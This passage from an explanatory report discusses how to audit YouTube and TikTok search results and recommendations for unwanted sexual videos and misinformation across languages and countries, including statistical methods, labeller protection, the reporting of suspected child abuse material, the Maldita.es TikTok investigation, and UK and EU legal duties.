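The study gives only percentages, but the numbers of videos can be inferred from the smallest categories. In the UK, sports videos made up 0.18%, which fits one video out of 549. The five inferred totals are probably right, because they add up to 3,336, the number the researchers report.

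Ethiopia's share is 6.9 points higher than the UK's. That gap would be statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 5.6 points, if every recommendation were an independent draw, but recommendations beside the same video resemble each other. For one starting video in this study, every recommendation was sexual and came from the same channel, so twenty such recommendations provide little more information than one.

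Statisticians allow for this with a design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recommendations per starting video, and ρ is the correlation between recommendations beside the same video. The study reports neither figure. If there were 20 recommendations per video and a correlation of 0.3, D would be 6.7, and the margin of error would be multiplied by the square root of D, about 2.6. The 6.9-point gap between Ethiopia and the UK would then have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

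The gap between Ethiopia and the United States is 26.5 points, plus or minus about 13 on the same assumptions. Even if all 20 recommendations beside each video were perfectly correlated, the margin would be about 23 points, still smaller than the gap. Starting videos from the same channel may also resemble each other, which would widen the margin, but chance is still a poor explanation for a gap this large.

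Something other than the viewer's country could explain the differences. The Saudi total is nearly twice the American one, which is odd if the researchers opened the same videos everywhere and recorded panels of the same length. They may have started from different videos in each country, and Ethiopia's may have led to worse recommendations. They also don't say whether they collected all five sets on the same days. The VPN is a less likely explanation, since they also used one for Saudi Arabia, which had the lowest share.

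Poorer countries didn't consistently get less protection. The UK had the second-highest share, about twice that of the US. The United Arab Emirates had more than twice the share of neighbouring Saudi Arabia, though both countries ban pornography and have many Ethiopian migrants. That gap of almost 20 points also exceeds its margin of error, about 12. Wealth, English and strict law alone therefore don't explain the differences between countries.

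The other recommendations offer only weak evidence that YouTube adjusted its suggestions to the viewer's location. Video blogs, including those by Ethiopians living in the Middle East, made up 12.7% of the Saudi recommendations and only 0.3% of the Ethiopian ones, but they also made up 11.8% of those in the UK.

### The same English searches in two countries

Jung and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison of places, though their subject was COVID misinformation. They chose Los Angeles, Houston and Jacksonville in the United States, and Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town in South Africa. For ten days in early 2023, automated browsers in all six cities ran the same 48 English queries at the same times. Each city had two identical browsers to measure random variation.

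They had tested this approach on a smaller scale first. To compare two pages of results, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of videos on both pages divided by the number on either. The effect of place is then

G = min(J₁, J₂) − J₁₂

where J₁ and J₂ are the indexes for the twins in each city, and J₁₂ is the index for two browsers in different cities. Subtracting from the lower of the twins' indexes makes the estimate cautious. If the twins disagree as much as the cities do, G is zero.

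G averaged 0.18 between Seattle and Cape Town for queries chosen mainly because they seemed likely to depend on place, such as "places nearby". Jung and colleagues describe this as 18% of the results differing, but that is not quite what the index measures. If the twins had matched perfectly, two pages of 50 results that differed in only five results each would share 45 of 55 distinct results, or 0.82, giving a G of 0.18.

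The main audit collected 915,440 search results, and a classifier labelled most of the 10,139 different videos. The researchers scored each page from −1 (every video opposed misinformation) to +1 (every video supported it), giving higher-ranked videos more weight. With YouTube's default ranking, the top ten results averaged −0.26 in the United States and −0.21 in South Africa. Both countries therefore got more videos against misinformation than for it, but South Africa's results were slightly worse.

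The effect is statistically large, as the researchers say, because the difference was steady. Their figures imply that all 30 of South Africa's daily city scores were worse than all 30 American ones. The gap itself is only 0.05, about what would result from replacing one neutral video in eighth place with one promoting misinformation. The scores also come from the same few queries repeated each day, so they are far from independent.

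Which country had more misinformation depended on how many results the researchers counted. Across all four ways of sorting results, South Africa had more in the top 10 and top 20, while the United States had more in the top 40 and top 50. South Africa did worse on three of the eight topics and the United States on one, with no significant difference on the other four. An audit of sexual videos could find a similar reversal, so the auditor should decide how many results to count before collecting them.

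Results can also differ between cities in the same country. Houston got more misinformation than Los Angeles, although the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.03, not "below 0.01" as the paper reports. Hussein and colleagues had found no such effect of location within the United States in 2019. Results from one city may therefore not represent the whole country, though the three South African cities did not differ significantly.

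The study used only English, so it could compare locations without the language also changing. But it didn't test how YouTube treats Zulu or Xhosa, and only about 10% of South Africans speak English at home.

### Kyrgyz words and Russian results

*Empire Amplifier* compared languages within one country, Kyrgyzstan. Parents there had told researchers that YouTube was teaching their children Russian. The team tested this with computers in Bishkek, the capital, and in Kochkor, a village in a region where hardly anyone speaks Russian as a first language. The computers needed no VPN, and the API would have helped little because Google doesn't list Kyrgyzstan as a supported region.

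The researchers opened YouTube's homepage 232 times in each place, using a new browser every time. In Bishkek, where people speak both Russian and Kyrgyz, videos in the two languages appeared about equally often. The mix was almost the same in Kochkor, even though its population is overwhelmingly Kyrgyz. YouTube apparently didn't adjust its recommendations to the language people speak locally.

For searches, the team took 144 popular terms from Google Trends and had a fluent speaker write each one in both languages. They ran the two versions of each term at the same time, so that changes over time wouldn't affect the comparison. Russian words mostly returned Russian videos, and Kyrgyz words mostly Kyrgyz ones. But 52 terms, including "Harry Potter" and "Minecraft", have the same spelling in both languages. For these, the odds of getting a Russian video were almost five times the odds of getting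 a Kyrgyz one, even though the browsers were set to prefer Kyrgyz.

The researchers suggest that YouTube treats these words as if they weren't Kyrgyz, but a larger supply of Russian videos about Harry Potter could have the same effect. Either way, the test is clever because speakers of both languages type the same query. An auditor could use it for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ge'ez script. If a singer's name is spelled the same in both, the results would show which language's videos YouTube ranks higher and whether the sexual videos are in the larger language.

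Students from a university in Bishkek who knew Kyrgyz, Russian and English labelled the languages in 10,741 different videos. Two students judged each video independently, and a third broke ties. Their agreement score, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The team found no public model at the time that could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, so software couldn't have done the labelling. Titles were also an unreliable guide to a video's language, because YouTube had automatically translated some English ones into Russian.

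The study is good evidence that a larger language can crowd out a smaller one, which might leave speakers of the smaller one with worse results in general. But none of its labels concerned sexual material, so it doesn't show that they get more sexual videos.

### Do small languages fare worse?

No study has yet shown that speakers of small languages see more sexual videos in answer to ordinary searches than speakers of large ones. The idea is plausible, and several findings suggest it, but each lacks something needed for a proper comparison.

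The Amharic audit covered one language, and the later health study didn't count sexual videos. Mozilla found a higher rate of regrets outside English-speaking countries, but that rate included every kind of regretted video. Jung and colleagues varied the location but kept the language the same. The Kyrgyz team compared languages but didn't look for sexual videos. The public figures on moderators' languages cover only the EU's official languages.

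The woman who found "no guardrails" in Amharic also knows English, so her impression deserves some weight. But people may search for different things in each language, perhaps lectures in English and songs in Amharic, and songs might bring up more sexual videos in any language.

### A comparison that could answer the question

A fair comparison would start with matched queries. The auditor could list 200 ordinary things people look for, such as a doctor, a religious song or advice about a fever, and have native speakers write the query they would type for each. Literal translation often isn't enough. The name of an American children's show, translated into Amharic, would be a poor match if few Ethiopian children watch it, so a popular local show would be better.

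The queries should also be equally popular, either by rank or by number of searches. Matching by rank, such as pairing the fifth most searched children's show in Amharic with the fifth most searched in English, compares what typical users of each language experience. Matching by number of searches would pair a hit in Amharic with a fairly obscure show in English. This tests whether YouTube treats the languages differently when demand is the same, but it can hide a real disadvantage, because low demand may be one reason small languages get poor results. It would be worth running both comparisons.

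To separate the effects of language and location, the auditor should run every query in both languages from both countries. In an invented example, sexual videos make up 8% of results for Amharic queries from Addis Ababa and 7% from London. For English queries, the shares are 3% and 2%. Language therefore makes a difference of five percentage points, and location a difference of one. If the auditor had searched only in Amharic from Addis Ababa and only in English from London, they could not have separated the two effects.

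All the searches should run on the same days, in signed-out browsers with the same interface language, and matched searches should run at the same moment. As in the South African study, running two identical browsers in each place would measure how much results vary at random. A smaller test could then change the interface language to see if it affects the results.

Native speakers should label the videos, with at least two people for each language. Results often include videos in other languages, so the team also needs someone who understands those. One group of labellers may be stricter than another, which would look like a difference between languages. To check, every group could label the same 100 clips without speech or writing, mixed in with the rest. If the Amharic speakers call 30 of them sexual and the English speakers call 20 sexual, the groups have different standards, and the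 auditor needs to account for that before comparing the rates.

The labellers should also count how many results answer the query. If Amharic pages contain more sexual videos and fewer relevant ones, a shortage of good videos may be part of the reason. If relevant videos are equally common in both languages but Amharic pages contain more forbidden videos, weaker moderation is a better explanation.

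If the true query rate is 10% in English and 20% in Amharic, an audit needs about 200 queries in each language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only 60 in each, it would probably miss it.

Even a perfect comparison of Amharic and English would apply only to those two languages, which differ in script, in where their speakers live and in what their uploaders post, as well as in the amount of digital text. To support a claim about small languages in general, an audit would need to compare several small languages with several large ones, preferably including pairs that share a script or a country.

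### The case for studying one language closely

Such a project would be expensive, and there are good arguments for spending the money on one community instead. Nigatu and Raji say that language, culture and identity combine differently in each place, and that researchers should prioritize detailed studies of particular groups over broad theories.

A comparison can only use queries that have a counterpart in every language, which excludes some of the most revealing ones. "Habesha Doctor" was among the worst queries in the Amharic audit, and it has no obvious Spanish equivalent. Someone filling in the same form for 12 languages could also easily have missed the fake doctors' channels, the explicit writing beside neutral pictures and the comments by migrant domestic workers.

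The Kyrgyz team found that copying their audit design had limits when they repeated it in Algeria. They had expected to look for French, the language of the former colonial power, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They couldn't say what this meant because they didn't know what worried Algerian families. In Kyrgyzstan, they had spent about eight months with 15 families before the audit, so they knew which question to ask.

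A close study also gives a platform enough information to act. YouTube can remove forbidden videos from 30 channels without knowing how Amharic compares with English. But claims about unequal treatment require a comparison, as do decisions about which languages most need more moderators or better software. It probably makes sense to study a few languages closely first, then use the findings to write the queries and labelling rules for a comparison.

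## Handling the material, reporting it and testing again

In any audit, somebody has to watch the videos. Some of them show real people who never agreed to be filmed, and a few may show children. The auditor also has to decide whom to tell about the findings and how to check months later whether the platform has fixed anything.

### Protecting labellers, participants and the people filmed

In Nigatu and Raji's Amharic audit, Nigatu labelled 12,649 videos by herself, some of them recordings of sexual violence. The researchers took breaks and checked in with each other. They also used HarmCheck, a framework for reducing the harm that such research can do to participants, readers and researchers.

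Adding a second labeller reduces each person's exposure only if the two divide the videos. If both watch every video, the total exposure doubles. If they both label the same 300, including many that look sexual, and divide the rest, each watches about 6,500, and the team can still measure how often they disagree. Labellers can also read the title and transcript first, keep the picture small and in greyscale, and stop as soon as the label is clear.

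The women interviewed for the Amharic study needed a different kind of protection. An ethics board approved the project, and each woman consented in writing and again aloud before recording began. When one participant turned out to be a former content moderator, the researchers left out even her participant number, because their table lists each number beside a profession and country.

The people in the videos had no say. A channel name, title or clear screenshot in a published paper could lead readers to a leaked recording. Nigatu and Raji therefore blurred images, replaced channel names and explicit words with placeholders, and kept their data private. Comments need similar care, since anyone can search for an exact quotation and find the account that posted it.

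Keeping the data private makes the study hard to check, because nobody else can relabel the doubtful videos or clear up the gaps in the published totals. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by publishing a table with one row per result, giving the query, country, rank and label but no title or video address. Other researchers could then recompute every rate. The auditor could share the addresses only with researchers who sign an agreement on how to handle them.

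### Suspected child abuse material

None of this applies to sexual material that may show a child. Possessing or copying it is a crime in most countries, and having good intentions is a weak defence. English courts have treated knowingly downloading or opening such an image as "making" one. US federal law offers a narrow defence to a person who has fewer than three images, promptly destroys or reports them, and lets nobody but the police see them. An audit team should get legal advice before it collects anything.

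A labeller who suspects that a sexual video shows a child should close it, make no copy and report it. The labeller should not keep watching to be sure of the person's age, because that is for the police or a hotline to judge. Taking a screenshot or sending the link to a colleague for a second opinion would spread the material. The Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US both accept reports of web addresses from the public, and INHOPE, an international network, lists hotlines elsewhere. If a child may be in immediate danger, the labeller should call the police.

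A script can save an illegal file before anyone has looked at it. The risk is lower if the script records addresses, titles and ranks but no video files or full-size thumbnails. If it still saves such a file, no one should open it, and the team should ask the hotline or police what to do. The results can list the video as "reported, not reviewed" so that it isn't counted as clean.

Auditors may come across this material without looking for it. In November 2026 Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, published an investigation of the trade in child abuse material on TikTok. Maldita.es' *TikTok* (2026) says the journalists expected to find sales channels and did not begin by searching for explicit videos, but found more than 1,000. Maldita.es' *Un juzgado de Madrid abre diligencias bajo secreto tras la denuncia* (2026) puts the total at 1,183 videos with 48 million views, found over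 35 days. The journalists used an account that had shown an interest in the trade, so the total doesn't indicate what ordinary searches return.

Before publishing, they reported a sample of 50 videos through the form open to any user. TikTok removed five and blocked another 13 (26%) only in Spain, according to *La Fiscalia investiga TikTok per l’abús sexual infantil* (2026), an article in Catalan. The company officially said it had found no breach of its rules or the law in the rest. Of the profiles behind the 18 removed or blocked videos, 47% stayed active, which must mean about eight profiles. After the story came out, TikTok said that it had acted to find and remove the content and had informed the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

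Maldita.es filed a complaint with prosecutors on 5 November, four days before its first article, and gave them a terabyte of evidence on 11 November. It got the authorities' attention, but an academic team shouldn't copy its methods. Reporting 50 videos is a reasonable test of a reporting system, but the team can use adult videos that break the rules for this, and should send every suspected abuse video to a hotline on the day someone finds it. No team should archive such evidence unless the police have asked for it.

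### What a platform needs to know

The auditor reports adult sexual videos to the platform, and a useful report includes enough detail for the platform's engineers to see the same page. It gives the query exactly as typed, in its original script, the date and time, the country, the interface language, whether the browser was signed in, and the rank of each sexual video. It also lists the rule each video breaks and the minute when it breaks it. If a video has a neutral picture but explicit Amharic writing, the report should include a translation.

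The easiest response for the company is to delete the listed videos. That is worth doing, but it doesn't change how the platform ranks videos. If a sexual video ranked fifth for "doctor" because its channel name began with "Dr.", a video from another such channel can take its place. The same can happen if the video ranked high because relevant ones were scarce or because people clicked on it. Suppose an auditor lists 40 sexual videos, the platform deletes them all, and another 100 like them sit just below the top 50. Some of those will move up, and a new audit could find nearly as many as before.

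A platform can also block the query itself, as TikTok did with some of the searches that Maldita.es had identified. The day after publication, TikTok restricted two of them in Spain, for some users and in some variants (Maldita.es, 2026). The journalists had raised one of the two with the company more than six months earlier, including in meetings. *TikTok modifica sus filtros de búsqueda a nivel mundial* (Maldita.es, 2026) reports that the journalists then found the searches still worked in other countries, and that TikTok extended the restrictions worldwide.

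Maldita.es also gave TikTok a list of 26 searches that led to abuse material or to people trading it. Maldita.es' *Le entregamos a TikTok 26 términos de búsqueda* (2026) reports that TikTok had restricted seven of them (27%) by 1 December, about three weeks after the first articles. TikTok accuses the foundation of not cooperating. That may be fair about other parts of the investigation, but it doesn't explain why the other 19 searches still worked when TikTok already had the list.

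Blocking makes sense for a search that nobody types innocently, but it doesn't help with the problem in the Amharic audit, because YouTube can't block "doctor" or the name of a children's show. For benign queries, YouTube has to improve the results by ignoring false metadata, demoting sexual videos when nothing in the query suggests the user wants them, or finding better videos to put above them. Clara Jiménez Cruz, who runs Maldita.es, made a similar point about TikTok, saying that this was ["not about applying a patch, but about fixing a systemic problem"] (Maldita.es, 2026).

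### Which queries to run again

A second audit should repeat the original queries with the same collection method, number of results, countries, labelling rules and, if possible, labellers. Switching from YouTube's API to the website between the two tests could change the rate more than any repair would.

Before reporting anything, the auditor can set aside a random third of the queries and keep them secret. The second test needs these because the company knows which queries were reported and could fix only those. If the secret queries improve as much as the reported ones, the company has probably fixed more than the queries it was given. But it can't act on queries it hasn't seen, so the auditor should hand them over soon after the second test. Suspected child abuse material must never be withheld in this way.

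New queries, drawn by the same rule as the first list, test whether the problem has moved to this year's songs and shows. They can't replace the queries set aside, because there are no earlier results to compare them with.

The auditor shouldn't repeat only the worst queries either, because their rates will tend to fall by chance. Suppose 60 queries each return two sexual videos on average, with random variation. The worst ten in the first test will average about 4.3. In the second test, those ten will average about two, so the auditor would report that the problem had more than halved when nothing had changed.

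A control helps with changes that have nothing to do with the repair. For an Amharic fix on YouTube, the control could be the same kinds of search in Tigrinya, if the company has changed nothing for that language. If the result rate falls from 8% to 3% in Amharic and from 7% to 6% in Tigrinya, the estimated effect of the fix is

(3 − 8) − (6 − 7) = −4 percentage points

This assumes that results in the two languages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Several earlier audits in both languages would make that easier to believe.

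### What a fall can mean

To interpret a fall in sexual results, the auditor should also check the URLs of the sexual videos found in the first test. YouTube's page for a missing video often shows whether YouTube or the uploader removed it.

| Reported queries | Queries kept secret | Original sexual videos | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sexual videos | No change | Gone | The company removed the listed videos only |
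| Fewer sexual videos | No change | Still online | It blocked or adjusted the listed queries by hand |
| Fewer sexual videos | Fewer | Still online | It changed the ranking or a filter |
| Fewer sexual videos | Fewer | Mostly gone | A wider removal, or uploaders left |

Supply can also change because of a government campaign, as may have happened on Douyin and Kwai in 2025, or because people have uploaded more good videos. In the second case the number of relevant results should rise too, so it is worth counting them in both tests.

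The location of the second test matters as well. Of the 50 videos that Maldita.es reported, 18 (36%) would have seemed to be gone when checked from Spain, but only the five that TikTok had removed (10%) would have been missing when checked from France. An auditor who checked only from Spain, where the story broke, would have counted more than three times as many removals as TikTok had made.

Random variation can also look like a repair. Suppose 30 of 60 queries return a sexual video in the first test and 20 do in the second. If 14 queries stopped returning one and four started, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If 25 stopped and 15 started, the totals are the same, but the probability is about 15%, which is weak evidence of an improvement. The auditor therefore needs to publish how many queries changed in each direction.

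TikTok's first fix for the suggestions that Global Witness reported either did not last or was never complete, so it seems sensible to test within a few weeks of a fix and again after six months.

### A before-and-after test of eating disorder videos

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, has run a test of this kind on YouTube twice. Gutelle describes both tests in *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do*. In 2024 the group set up an account as a 13-year-old girl, and one in three of the videos YouTube recommended to it contained harmful eating disorder content. In 2026 the group again used accounts representing teenage girls, and gave them a starting interest by entering searches that someone looking for such videos might type. One in nine of the recommended videos contained harmful eating disorder content that time.

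That is a fall of two-thirds, or 22 percentage points. If each round had collected only 100 independent recommendations, the margin of error on that drop would have been about 11 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The real margin depends heavily on the number of accounts.

YouTube had been tightening its rules on these videos and demoting them since before the first test, and CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, treats the fall as proof that the company can make its recommendations safer. That is plausible, but without a comparison topic, fewer uploads or a general change in recommendations could also account for some of the fall. Some searches now bring up a panel with sources of help, but dozens of harmful videos had no such panel. The fix seems to work well for the searches YouTube has listed and less well for everything else, though confirming this would require a test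 with unseen queries.

An audit of unwanted sexual videos could use CCDH's timetable and its repeated use of similar accounts, but not the searches CCDH used to prepare those accounts.

### Duties under UK and EU law

The children's codes under the UK's Online Safety Act have required platforms since 25 July 2025 to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children from seeing pornography, the BBC explains. Platforms must also adjust their algorithms to block content that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

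The duty to keep children away from pornography applies however they reach it, so it covers a platform's search results and suggestions as well as its feed. The Act's separate rules for search services apply to engines such as Google that search many sites. The Act defines pornography as material made mainly for sexual arousal, and the children's duty excludes text-only content. An explicit suggested search is therefore probably not pornography under the Act, even if the videos it leads to are. The codes also do little for an adult who searches for a hymn and gets a sexual video.

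The EU's Digital Services Act takes a broader approach. Article 35 requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and weaker protection of minors. It suggests eleven kinds of measures, such as testing and adapting recommendation systems, but doesn't set a maximum rate of sexual results. A platform could argue that a few sexual videos in Amharic searches are not a systemic risk. The best reply would be an audit that measures how many children see them. The Act is harder to apply to legal pornography shown to adults.

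The Spanish case involved several authorities. The youth ministry demanded explanations from TikTok and raised the possibility of suspending it, according to Euronews' *Spain* (2026). The data protection agency replied that it had no power to close the platform. According to laSexta's *Protección de Datos requiere información a TikTok por los contenidos de pederastia* (2026), the agency asked Maldita.es and TikTok for information and would then order specific links blocked. It also planned to pass the case to the European Commission and to the Irish data protection authority, because TikTok has its European headquarters in Ireland.

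Maldita.es' *Spain's Attorney General's Office takes TikTok to court* (2026) reports that on 13 November Spain's chief prosecutor for cybercrime filed a criminal complaint against TikTok's Spanish company over child abuse material and asked for the urgent removal of the videos. By 1 December a Madrid court had opened a confidential investigation. The court has not found TikTok guilty, and the case does not concern unwanted adult videos in ordinary searches.

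### Data that researchers can request

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. Those who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests can ask a platform for data that is already public on its site. Researchers at universities and similar organisations can also apply to a national regulator for access to internal data. For YouTube and TikTok, that is the Irish regulator. The UK's Online Safety Act does not itself give researchers an equivalent right, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create one by regulation.

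Researchers could use internal data to answer questions that they can't answer with outside audits. For 200 Amharic queries, a team could request the number of searches, the results that people saw, and how often they clicked on each. It could then work out how many people saw a sexual video and whether clicks had pushed it up the page. But such a request has to concern systemic risks in the EU, so it could cover Amharic speakers in Germany or Italy but not the far larger number in Ethiopia.
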